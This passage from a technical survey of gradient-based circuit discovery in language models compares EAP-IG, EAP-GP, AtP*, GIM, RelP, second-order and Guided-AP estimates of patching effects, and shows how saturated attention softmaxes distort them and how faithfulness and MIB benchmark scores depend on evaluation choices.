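| Task | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
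| Indirect object identification | +17.6 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | +11.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Hypernymy | +11.6 | +9.7 | +4.9 |
| Capital and country | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Gender bias | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Greater-than | −0.5 | +3.9 | +0.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.7% is the first entry, apart from a small rounding difference. It is a rise of 17.7 percentage points, from 62.4% to 80.1%. For indirect object identification, EAP-GP's advantage depends heavily on circuit size, since EAP-IG was slightly ahead in circuits with 1% of the edges. The advantage also nearly disappears in the largest model. The gain on hypernymy is more consistent. For greater-than in GPT-2 Small, the paper reports two different sets of figures for circuits of the same size, and EAP-GP is ahead in one and behind in the other.

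EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on indirect object identification, while EAP-IG took 49.7. With as much time as EAP-GP, EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps or several times as many prompts, but the paper doesn't compare the methods at equal running time. The paper used the logit difference as its metric. Switching to KL divergence avoided a similar shortfall in experiments by Hanna and colleagues, and it takes less compute, so it is a reasonable remedy to try first.

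EAP-IG did better in the September 2026 comparison in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The comparison used two versions of GPT-2 Small, one with further standard training and one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. It measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size for indirect object identification.

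| Method | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP | −0.97 | −0.70 |

An area can be negative because a small circuit can do worse than the fully corrupted model. The maximum is about 10.4, so even EAP-IG seems to do badly, although its 1,000-edge circuit in the standard model reached 87% faithfulness. The area heavily weights tiny circuits and doesn't directly test the circuits of about 800 edges where Zhang and colleagues found the large gain.

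Several other choices differed. Zhang and colleagues built circuits with a greedy search, while the main comparison took the edges with the highest absolute scores. The selection rule does not explain the reversal, because a greedy search only increased EAP-IG's advantage on this task. The corrupted prompts may matter more. Zhang and colleagues replaced one mention of a name with a third name, which left the model with almost no preference between the original two. The 2026 comparison swapped the two names, so the other name became the right answer. Heads that switch from one name to the other then resemble the case saturated at both ends. For a gap from 8 to −8, five unit steps of EAP-GP give 0.233, compared with 0.947 for EAP-IG.

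The replication also had no public reference code. It computed a single path at the input embeddings and used it for every edge, whereas the published formula defines a separate path for each sender's activation. Zhang and colleagues probably did something similar. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders, so separate paths would need about 300 times as many passes as EAP-IG, but EAP-GP took less than five times as long. Even so, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does not rule out a bug and draws no general conclusion about the method.

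Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report mixed results from another implementation in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They scored whole heads and feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all had a faithfulness of 1.000 when the rest of the model received corrupted activations, but 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 respectively when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. EAP-GP recovered 67% of the 15 heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, compared with 60% for the other two. This was a single run, and plain EAP did best in the zero-ablation test, so the result is weak evidence about saturation. But neither reimplementation reproduced the large gain in faithfulness, and EAP-IG with more steps is the safer choice until one does.

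### Looking at the path

Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradients against position on the path. For a useful plot, take a few prompts and about 20 points on each path, and record two quantities at every point:

- the output $F$, or the loss for EAP-IG
- the total size of the contributions, $\sum_i|(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i|$

The second quantity is easier to interpret than the length of the gradient vector because it has the same units as the slope of the output. If it is much larger than that slope, the contributions are cancelling. In the artificial example, the slope is 0 at 60% of the way along the path, and the contributions there have a total size of 5.76.

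For EAP-IG, this sum should use the embeddings, because they move in a straight line. The passes that compute the scores already provide both quantities, so plotting at the points those passes use requires no extra passes.

If the output and the contributions are both flat along a stretch of the path, that stretch is harmless, and the remaining steps belong where the output changes. If the output jumps between two neighbouring points, the path needs more points there. If the output is flat but the contributions are large, computing the scores with and without that stretch shows how much it affects them. Scores that barely change need no repair. If the ranking changes, patching the components that moved most can help test whether their cancelling gradients are real effects or an artefact of the blends, which the plot can't show.

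A plot of the model's output along the path can look smooth even when one attention head switches abruptly, because the output combines many components. Plotting attention weights at the same points for each head that matters to the conclusion can reveal these switches. If a weight jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between consecutive points, the steps have missed the part of the path where that head's gradient is large.

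## Correcting the softmax without a path

The softmax has a known formula, so instead of taking many gradients along an integration path, a program can evaluate it once with the clean query and once with the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues added this step to attribution patching. Other researchers change how gradients pass back through attention or correct the estimate afterward. These methods can be more accurate than a single gradient, but several still miss the effect of a query or key when the softmax is saturated.

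### Recomputing the attention weights

Patching a query first changes the attention weights, then everything that depends on them. Attribution patching uses a gradient for both stages. Kramár and colleagues use the real softmax for the first stage and a gradient only for the second:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and backpropagate to get the gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to each attention weight.
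3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys, and compute the attention weights that result.
4. Multiply each weight's change by its gradient and add up the products.

For a query whose attention weights are $a_k$, the estimate is

$$\hat I_Q=\sum_k\big(a_k^{\text{patched}}-a_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

A key affects every query that can attend to it, so the estimate for key $t$ also sums over the queries $q$:

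$$\hat I_K(t)=\sum_q\sum_k\big(a_{qk}^{(t)}-a_{qk}^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{qk}}\bigg|_{\text{clean}},$$

where $a_{qk}^{(t)}$ is the weight from query $q$ to key $k$ after patching key $t$ alone.

Computed naively, the second formula takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. It can be reduced to the square, because changing one key's score rescales all the other weights by the same factor. If patching key $t$ changes its score by $d$ for some query, that query's contribution simplifies to

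$$\frac{a_t(e^{d}-1)\,(g_t-\bar g)}{1+a_t(e^{d}-1)},\qquad \bar g=\sum_k a_k g_k,$$

where $a_k$ are the clean weights and $g_k$ their gradients. For a very small $d$ this is $a_t\,d\,(g_t-\bar g)$, the ordinary gradient estimate. The calculation needs 32-bit precision. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds a weight of 0.99966 to 1, which makes the result zero again.

Correcting all the queries and keys in a model adds less than two forward passes of compute to attribution patching. This is much less compute than a path with many steps requires.

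In the two-key head, suppose the corrupted query reduces the score gap from 8 to 0. The correction recomputes the weight as 0.5, a change of 0.4997. Because the head's output is linear in its weights, multiplying this change by the gradient gives the exact effect, whereas attribution patching gave 0.0027. The result is also exact for a gap of 40, for which five steps along a path were too few, and for a head whose gap changes from 8 to −8.

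### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on the language model Pythia-12B. In the clean prompt, the model had to give the country for the city Barcelona, and the corrupted prompt used Beijing instead. They treated every head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. They measured each component's effect by activation patching, then compared this true ranking with the ranking from attribution patching.

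Attribution patching ranked many important components, mostly queries and keys, far too low. Patching many of these caused a large change in some attention weight, as one would expect if the softmax was saturated. Recomputing the weights removed most of these errors. This is direct evidence that saturation hides important components in a real model, though the rankings were compared on one pair of prompts.

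The correction also helped across 120 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. Kramár and colleagues compared it with methods that patch components in groups or random subsets, but not with integrated gradients.

### Where the estimate is still linear

The correction evaluates one softmax exactly and treats everything after it as linear. Suppose the first head's weight $a$ sets the score gap of a second two-key head in a later layer to $16a-8$. Patching the first head's query moves $a$ from 0.99966 to 0.5, so the second gap falls from about 8 to 0 and the second head's weight falls by 0.4997. The correction computes the change in $a$ exactly but multiplies it by the second head's gradient, which is small because that head is saturated, so it estimates a fall of only 0.0027.

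Integrating along a path that moves the first gap from 0 to 8 involves evaluating both softmaxes. The estimate is 0.241 with five midpoints and 0.499 with 20. This takes more steps than for one head because two softmaxes in a row make the switch sharper.

The correction also applies only to the queries and keys themselves. If a neuron in an earlier layer writes the information that a query reads, the neuron's gradient still passes through the saturated softmax, so the neuron gets almost no score even when the query's score is right. One could recompute the query without that neuron's contribution, but this takes a separate calculation for each earlier component. The correction is therefore suited to finding which queries and keys matter, while EAP-IG is still useful for scoring the edges into a query.

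### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, even without saturation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, 20 times too small. Recomputing the softmax at the component doesn't correct this error.

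Kramár and colleagues address it with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, the pass that blocks the indirect route in the example gives 1.00, the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten give 0.0025 each. The adjusted average is 0.093, which is almost twice the true effect but large enough for the component to be noticed and patched.

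GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. It helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*, and Kramár and colleagues add a sampling test for components it still misses.

### Flattening the softmax in the backward pass

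In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) study a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens that supply the same information, and ignores a third. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, so the output hardly changes, even though lowering both scores would change it a lot.

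If $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to weight $a_k$, the gradient with respect to score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

This can be close to zero in two ways. In ordinary saturation, one weight is near 1 and the others are near 0, so every product $a_ja_k$ is tiny. In self-repair, the weights can be moderate, but the tokens that get attention have nearly equal gradients, so $g_j-g_k$ is small.

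The distinction matters because patching a query or key alone reveals saturation but not self-repair. Take three keys with scores 8, 8 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Setting one of the high scores to 0 changes the output by only 0.00017, while setting both to 0 changes it by 0.333. The near-zero gradient is a fair estimate of the first effect. AtP\* would also correctly estimate an effect near zero for either key, because it considers patching one key at a time. Integrated gradients, with both scores varied along the same path, attributes 0.167 to each.

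Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to attribute the joint effect with one backward pass. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but calculates the softmax gradient as if all the scores had been divided by a temperature above 1. This flattens the weights used in the gradient, so tokens with little attention count for more and the gradient no longer vanishes.

Raising the temperature also increases the gradient of an ordinary saturated head. In the two-key head with a gap of 8, a temperature of 2 raises the derivative of the weights from 0.000335 to 0.0177, and a temperature of 4 raises it to 0.105. Multiplied by the change of 8, these give 0.141 and 0.840, compared with a true effect of 0.4997. GIM can therefore give a saturated head a noticeable score, but the size of that score depends on the temperature. Edin and colleagues say they developed this part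 of the method empirically, choosing what best approximated joint ablation.

GIM also treats the scale factor in normalisation layers as a constant, because these layers amplify the remaining components when one is removed. It halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Edin and colleagues use the example of a query $4x$ and a key $5x$, whose product is $20x^2$. Moving $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient at 3 predicts a drop of 360, so halving the gradient gives the right answer.

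Halving the ordinary gradient's estimate works here because the baseline is zero. If $x$ instead goes from 3 to 2, the true change is 100, but the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and halving it gives 60. Integrated gradients gives the right answer for both baselines. Activations on matched prompts often differ only slightly, so halving can easily make the estimate for a single component worse.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on *MIB* by replacing EAP's gradients with GIM's in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. They report state-of-the-art results in a comparison that included EAP-IG. This supports using GIM to find faithful circuits, which must work when many components are ablated at once, so credit for joint effects is useful. But they found that changing normalisation and multiplication together improved results considerably more than changing either alone, so the overall result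 does not show how much the softmax change contributes.

### Freezing the attention weights

Relevance patching (RelP) instead treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. A query or key in the two-key head therefore gets a score of exactly zero, whatever its true effect. The rule is exact for value vectors within the head if the queries and keys don't change, because the head's output is then linear in its values.

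In the version of RelP that Arora and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B, three other rules make the rest of the network linear. RelP holds the scale factor of the normalisation layers fixed and halves gradients at multiplications, as GIM does. The activation function in the feedforward blocks multiplies its input $x$ by the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed, so the slope becomes $\sigma(x)$ instead of the true derivative.

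This last rule is equivalent to integrating from zero. The average slope of $x\sigma(x)$ between 0 and $x$ is its total change divided by the distance, which is $\sigma(x)$. RelP therefore matches the integral for this function without any integration steps, provided the baseline is zero. With a corrupted activation as the baseline, RelP and the integral can differ. If $x$ goes from 4 to 2, the function falls by 2.17. The fixed slope predicts a fall of 1.96, and the ordinary gradient predicts 2.11.

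These shortcuts help explain why RelP did better than ten-step integration in most of the comparisons by Arora and colleagues, who also report that RelP was the best attribution method on *MIB*. Edin and colleagues did not list RelP among the methods they compared, so the two claims of best performance don't settle whether RelP or GIM is better. The methods clearly differ in how they handle saturated attention, since GIM enlarges the gradient through the softmax and RelP removes it.

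### Adding a second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate instead of the backward pass. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, they approximate the effect on the metric $M$ as

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The first term is attribution patching. The new term uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, to account for how the gradient changes along the patch. A program can compute $H\delta$ by differentiating $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more, without building the huge matrix $H$.

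Adding a second-order term barely improves the estimate for a saturated softmax, because the second derivative is also close to zero there. Suppose patching a component moves the gap between the two keys' scores in a later two-key head from 8 to 0. The second-order term raises the estimated effect on the attention weight from 0.0027 to 0.0134, but the true effect is 0.4997.

Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides the patch into equal steps and applies the correction at each one. With five steps, it uses ten backward passes and gives 0.476. But this is a path method, and integrated gradients with ten midpoints gives 0.4997 with the same number of backward passes.

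They tested both versions on attention heads, using the head's output as the component. The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. A dash marks a comparison they considered infeasible.

| Model and task | Single gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | IG, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
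| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |

Five second-order steps and ten integration steps take the same number of backward passes. They were statistically tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the second-order method was better on the other two by less than half a percentage point. One second-order step usually improved on the single gradient, but it more than doubled the error for indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the patch was too large for the approximation.

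The integrated gradients here follow a separate path for each head, with everything else kept clean, so the estimates should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of steps increases. Yet on Gemma-2-2B both methods leave an error of about 41%, and on Pythia-410M going from 10 to 35 integration steps raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Too few steps are therefore unlikely to explain these errors. The scores and the patching measurements may not correspond to exactly the same intervention.

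GIM's poor results are consistent with its success on circuits, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge, because it is designed to estimate joint effects. Halving gradients may also contribute to the poor results. If patching a head changes only the values that a later head reads, and not the later head's attention weights, halving the gradient there gives half the true effect. In a separate test covering all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM had an error of 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching. Most heads have small effects, so this result is weak evidence about GIM's accuracy on the most important ones.

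The same test gives an error of 2.9% for AtP\*, but that figure comes from a reimplementation whose description differs from the original method. In any case, the query–key correction wouldn't change the score of a head's output, because the output comes after the softmax. Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error arises further downstream is therefore not evidence against correcting the softmax when the components are queries and keys.

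### What the second-order term costs

A second-order correction for one component takes one forward and two backward passes. If each head has its own run, patching the head takes only one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Integrating along a separate path for each head would take even more compute than the correction, so there would be no reason to do it. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take 25 days on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B.

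They also describe a version in which all heads share the same backward passes. This takes far less compute, but it changes the term for head $i$ to $\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which adds the head's interactions with every other head to its own curvature $H_{ii}$. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the combined size of these interactions in Qwen3-8B was typically 77 times a head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included.

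The second-order term may be more useful as a warning than as a correction. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a component as unreliable if the ratio is above about 0.3. For the head with a gap of 8, the ratio is 4. Both terms are tiny there, but the ratio still shows that the gradient changes quickly relative to its size. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching ranked one head 27th for indirect object identification, although its true rank was 7th. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

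The warning produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Patching the flagged components is better than adding a second-order term to their estimates, at least when they act through saturated attention.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

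Zhang and colleagues use exact patching on a few components to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, starts with attribution patching and a fixed number of patches, such as 256 for one layer:

1. Rank the components by the size of their estimates and divide the ranking into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a random sample of 64 components, drawn equally from the groups, and calculate the error of each estimate.
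3. Add the median error to the estimate of every component not yet patched.
4. Use the remaining 192 patches on the components with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the measured effects.

This helps because errors on one prompt are often in the same direction. On the feedforward neurons of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

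The next table compares methods on indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects. The second-order and integrated methods correct only 256 neurons.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
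| AtP\*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points per neuron | 1.31% | 74 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points per neuron | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125 |

Integrating over 256 neurons with eight points each took longer than patching all 14,336, which confirms that separate paths are a poor substitute for patching. The table is not evidence against EAP-IG, which handles all the edges together at each step. It also does not test saturated attention, because neurons are not queries or keys and the estimates for most of them were already accurate.

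Guided-AP is badly suited to finding a saturated query. Its median shift corrects the typical error, which may be tiny, and it chooses most of its patches by the size of the estimates. It would probably neither patch nor properly correct a query with a true effect of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.0027.

A second version learns each component's usual error from earlier prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,600 measurements from 50 prompts. Compared with uncorrected attribution patching, it cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B.

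This version could in principle learn that a certain head is always underestimated, but it also chooses which heads to measure by the size of their estimates, and on factual recall it measured only 13% to 18% of them. A practitioner worried about saturation should use some of the patches on components whose attention weights differ most between the two prompts, even if their estimated effects are near zero.

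### Choosing a method and combining it with integration

| Method | What it scores | What it handles exactly | Cost | Use with integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP\* query–key correction | Queries and keys | The softmax of the scored head | Attribution patching plus under two forward passes | Integrate the part after the attention weights |
| GIM | Edges, components or input words | No softmax; it enlarges the gradient | One modified backward pass | Possible on blended prompts, but the temperature still affects the scores |
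| RelP | Neurons, features and edges | The effect of values when attention is fixed | One modified backward pass | Freezing attention removes the effect that the path should recover |
| Second-order correction | Any activation | Effects that are quadratic in the patch | Two backward passes, per component if isolated | The version with several steps already follows a path |
| Guided-AP | Any component that can be patched | Everything, for patched components only | Attribution patching plus one forward pass per patch | Integrated scores can replace the initial estimates |

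The AtP\* correction is the natural first choice for listing the queries and keys that matter on a prompt, because it needs no step count and is exact for the softmax most likely to cause errors. Integration is more useful for components further upstream, or when several saturated heads follow one another.

The two methods can be combined by recomputing the first softmax exactly and integrating only from the attention weights onwards. In the example with two heads in a row, the path would move the first head's weight in a straight line from 0.5 (patched) to 0.99966 (clean). The second head's score gap then rises steadily from 0 to 8, and five midpoints give an estimate of 0.4996, compared with 0.241 from five midpoints over the first head's score gap.

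A separate path for every query would again take more compute than patching. One path per layer, moving all the attention weights from their corrupted to their clean values, would keep the compute manageable. The average gradients along this path could replace the clean gradients in the AtP\* formulas, though each score would depend partly on the other weights that move with it. Reusing the gradients from EAP-IG's blended prompts would take even less compute but can be much less accurate. In the two-head example it gives 0.074, because at four of the five blends the first head has already switched and the second head is saturated.

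## Checking the scores against interventions

All the methods so far produce estimates. To check an estimate, a researcher has to change the model's activations and measure how the output changes. The table lists four ways to check scores, roughly in order of how many extra model runs they take.

| Check | Extra runs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness gap | Two at most | Whether the steps approximate the integral well | Whether the integral measures the effect of interest |
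| Circuit faithfulness | One per prompt pair for each circuit | Whether the chosen set reproduces the behaviour | Which individual scores are wrong |
| Patching the top-scored items | One per item and prompt pair | Which high scores are false positives | Important items with low scores |
| Patching random subsets of the rest | One per subset | How large a missed effect could be | Items that matter only in combination |

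### The completeness gap and single patches

The completeness gap, which is the sum of the scores minus the actual change in output, tests only the numerical integration. It was zero in the earlier example even though two variables with no effect of their own scored 2 and −2. The gap is also uninformative for scores that don't have to add up to the change in output, such as those of GIM, EAP-GP and most edges in EAP-IG.

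Patching the top-scored items one by one finds false positives. For the top 300 edges of GPT-2 Small, this takes 300 runs per prompt pair, compared with 32,491 runs to patch all the edges. Kramár and colleagues judge scoring methods by the total number of runs needed to find and confirm the most important components. This measure penalises false negatives much more heavily than false positives.

A high score with a small patching effect is not always an error. When either of two keys can substitute for the other, both may score highly on a joint path even though patching one alone has little effect. Patching both together distinguishes this case from a false positive.

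### Bounding what the scores missed

Checking for false negatives is harder, because there can be millions of components with low scores. Kramár and colleagues use a statistical test that puts an upper limit on the largest effect that the scores missed:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the others, including each one with the same small probability.
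3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. Repeat this with many new subsets.
4. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect.
5. Find the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data rule out, at the chosen confidence level, that any of these components has an effect of $\theta$ or more.

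The last step uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally. For one component it amounts to

$$\theta=|\bar d|+t\cdot\mathrm{SE},$$

where $\bar d$ is the difference from step 4, $\mathrm{SE}$ is its standard error, and $t$ depends on the confidence level. Suppose the difference is 0.010 and its standard error is 0.020. At 99% confidence $t$ is about 2.33, so the component's effect is probably below 0.057. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and lower the limit to 0.033. The limit for the whole group is the highest limit of any component in it.

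Every run provides information about every component, and each run can use a new prompt pair. On a large dataset, the test can therefore take much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair. On a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues found the largest missed effect fairly early. Across a set of pairs with no large missed effect, the limit kept falling as they added runs.

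The test uses real patches instead of gradients, so it can detect a query's effect even when the softmax is saturated. For a query with a true effect of 0.5, the test would measure a difference of about 0.5. The test doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the top components, so it should also work for edges ranked by EAP-IG.

Its weak point is the assumption that effects add up. If each component enters a subset with 5% probability, two interchangeable keys appear together in only one subset in 400. Each key's difference would then be close to zero, even if patching both had a large effect.

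### One circuit, several verdicts

Faithfulness tests the whole set of selected edges. Hanna and colleagues' figures for indirect object identification provide a worked example. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name by 3.80 logits on the clean prompts and by 0.03 on the corrupted ones. Suppose a circuit reaches 2.30 when every edge outside it carries its corrupted value. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{2.30-0.03}{3.80-0.03}=\frac{2.27}{3.77}=0.60.$$

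The circuit therefore preserves 60% of the difference that the corruption makes. But this number depends on several choices unrelated to the accuracy of the scores.

| Choice | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $(2.30-0.03)/(3.80-0.03)$ | 0.60 |
| Measure the probability of the right name, out of the two names | $(0.909-0.507)/(0.978-0.507)$ | 0.85 |
| Swap the two names in the corrupted prompt, so the model prefers the other name by 3.80 | $(2.30+3.80)/(3.80+3.80)$ | 0.80 |
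| Leave out edges that hurt performance, so the circuit reaches 4.80 | $(4.80-0.03)/(3.80-0.03)$ | 1.27 |

The second row is calculated as if the average logit difference came from a single prompt. With this metric, the circuit just passes the 0.85 threshold that Hanna and colleagues used, but it falls far short with logit difference. The third row is correct only if the circuit still reaches 2.30 with the new corrupted activations, which it might not. In the last row, the circuit performs better than the model but describes it less accurately.

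The type of ablation also affects the faithfulness score. Seth and colleagues tested an EAP-IG circuit that was fully faithful when they replaced the activations outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Zeroing also removes what the clean and corrupted prompts share. Both results are valid, so a faithfulness score should be reported with the ablation, the rule for selecting edges and the metric.

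### A benchmark with two measures

*MIB* fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Each prompt has a set corrupted partner, and the metric is the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers. There are four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt itself states (MCQA)
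- ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 Small can do only the first task, and only Llama is tested on arithmetic and the Challenge questions. This leaves eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

For each combination, the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary measures are

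$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from behaving like the model, and 0 is best. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.27 would improve CPR but worsen CMD. Edin and colleagues note that the metrics also differ in how edges are ranked, with signed scores used for CPR and absolute scores for CMD.

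Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with at most 2% of the edges account for about 2% of the area, while those with more than half the edges account for half of it. Suppose one method's circuits go from useless to perfect at 1% of the edges and another's at 5%. Their CMD scores would be about 0.007 and 0.034, even though the second method needs circuits five times as large. Small differences in CMD can therefore matter a lot to someone who wants a circuit small enough to study.

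### Where integration helped

The next table compares plain EAP with its two integrated versions, one that blends the inputs and one that interpolates activations inside the model. The CPR figures are those listed by Edin and colleagues. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7 and a CPR of about 0.3.

| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: activations |
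|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
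| MCQA, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

On CPR, EAP-IG on inputs beat EAP in all eleven combinations of task and model. On CMD, it was better in four, tied in four and worse in three. Its small advantage in average CMD comes entirely from IOI in Qwen. Without that row, EAP has the better average, 0.068 compared with 0.073. EAP-IG on activations has the second-best average on CPR and the worst on CMD.

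The sign of the scores may explain much of the difference between the two measures. On IOI in Qwen, EAP does no better than random circuits on CPR but far better on CMD. It seems to identify edges that matter but not to reliably distinguish those that help from those that hurt. Integration is therefore most clearly worth the extra passes when the researcher wants only the components that support a behaviour.

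The losses on CMD are mostly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. The corrupted prompts for these tasks change the answer letters or the order of the answers, which alters more of the prompt than replacing one name. The path may then be too long for the benchmark's five steps. Repeating the Llama runs with 20 steps would test this explanation.

*MIB* also includes a small model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. It scores each method on this model by the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG on inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG on activations 0.81. Integrating over inputs therefore gave no benefit on the only test with a known circuit, though one artificial model is weak evidence.

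Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28 on that test. It also had a CMD of 0.49 on IOI in Qwen, much worse than EAP's 0.15, although it was the best method on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Exact patching is slow, so *MIB* used fewer examples for it, which may explain part of its poor results. The rest may come from the difference between patching single edges and ablating thousands together, so a circuit's faithfulness shouldn't be used to test whether its scores match the effects of single patches.

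### Methods that beat or match EAP-IG

GIM, which changes the backward pass instead of integrating, had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs, and scored higher in all eleven combinations. Edin and colleagues found the two methods comparable on CMD and suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive from negative effects. An ensemble that combines EAP-IG with a learned mask also beat EAP-IG on the three combinations for which they list results, with CPR scores of 2.23, 1.88 and 1.22.

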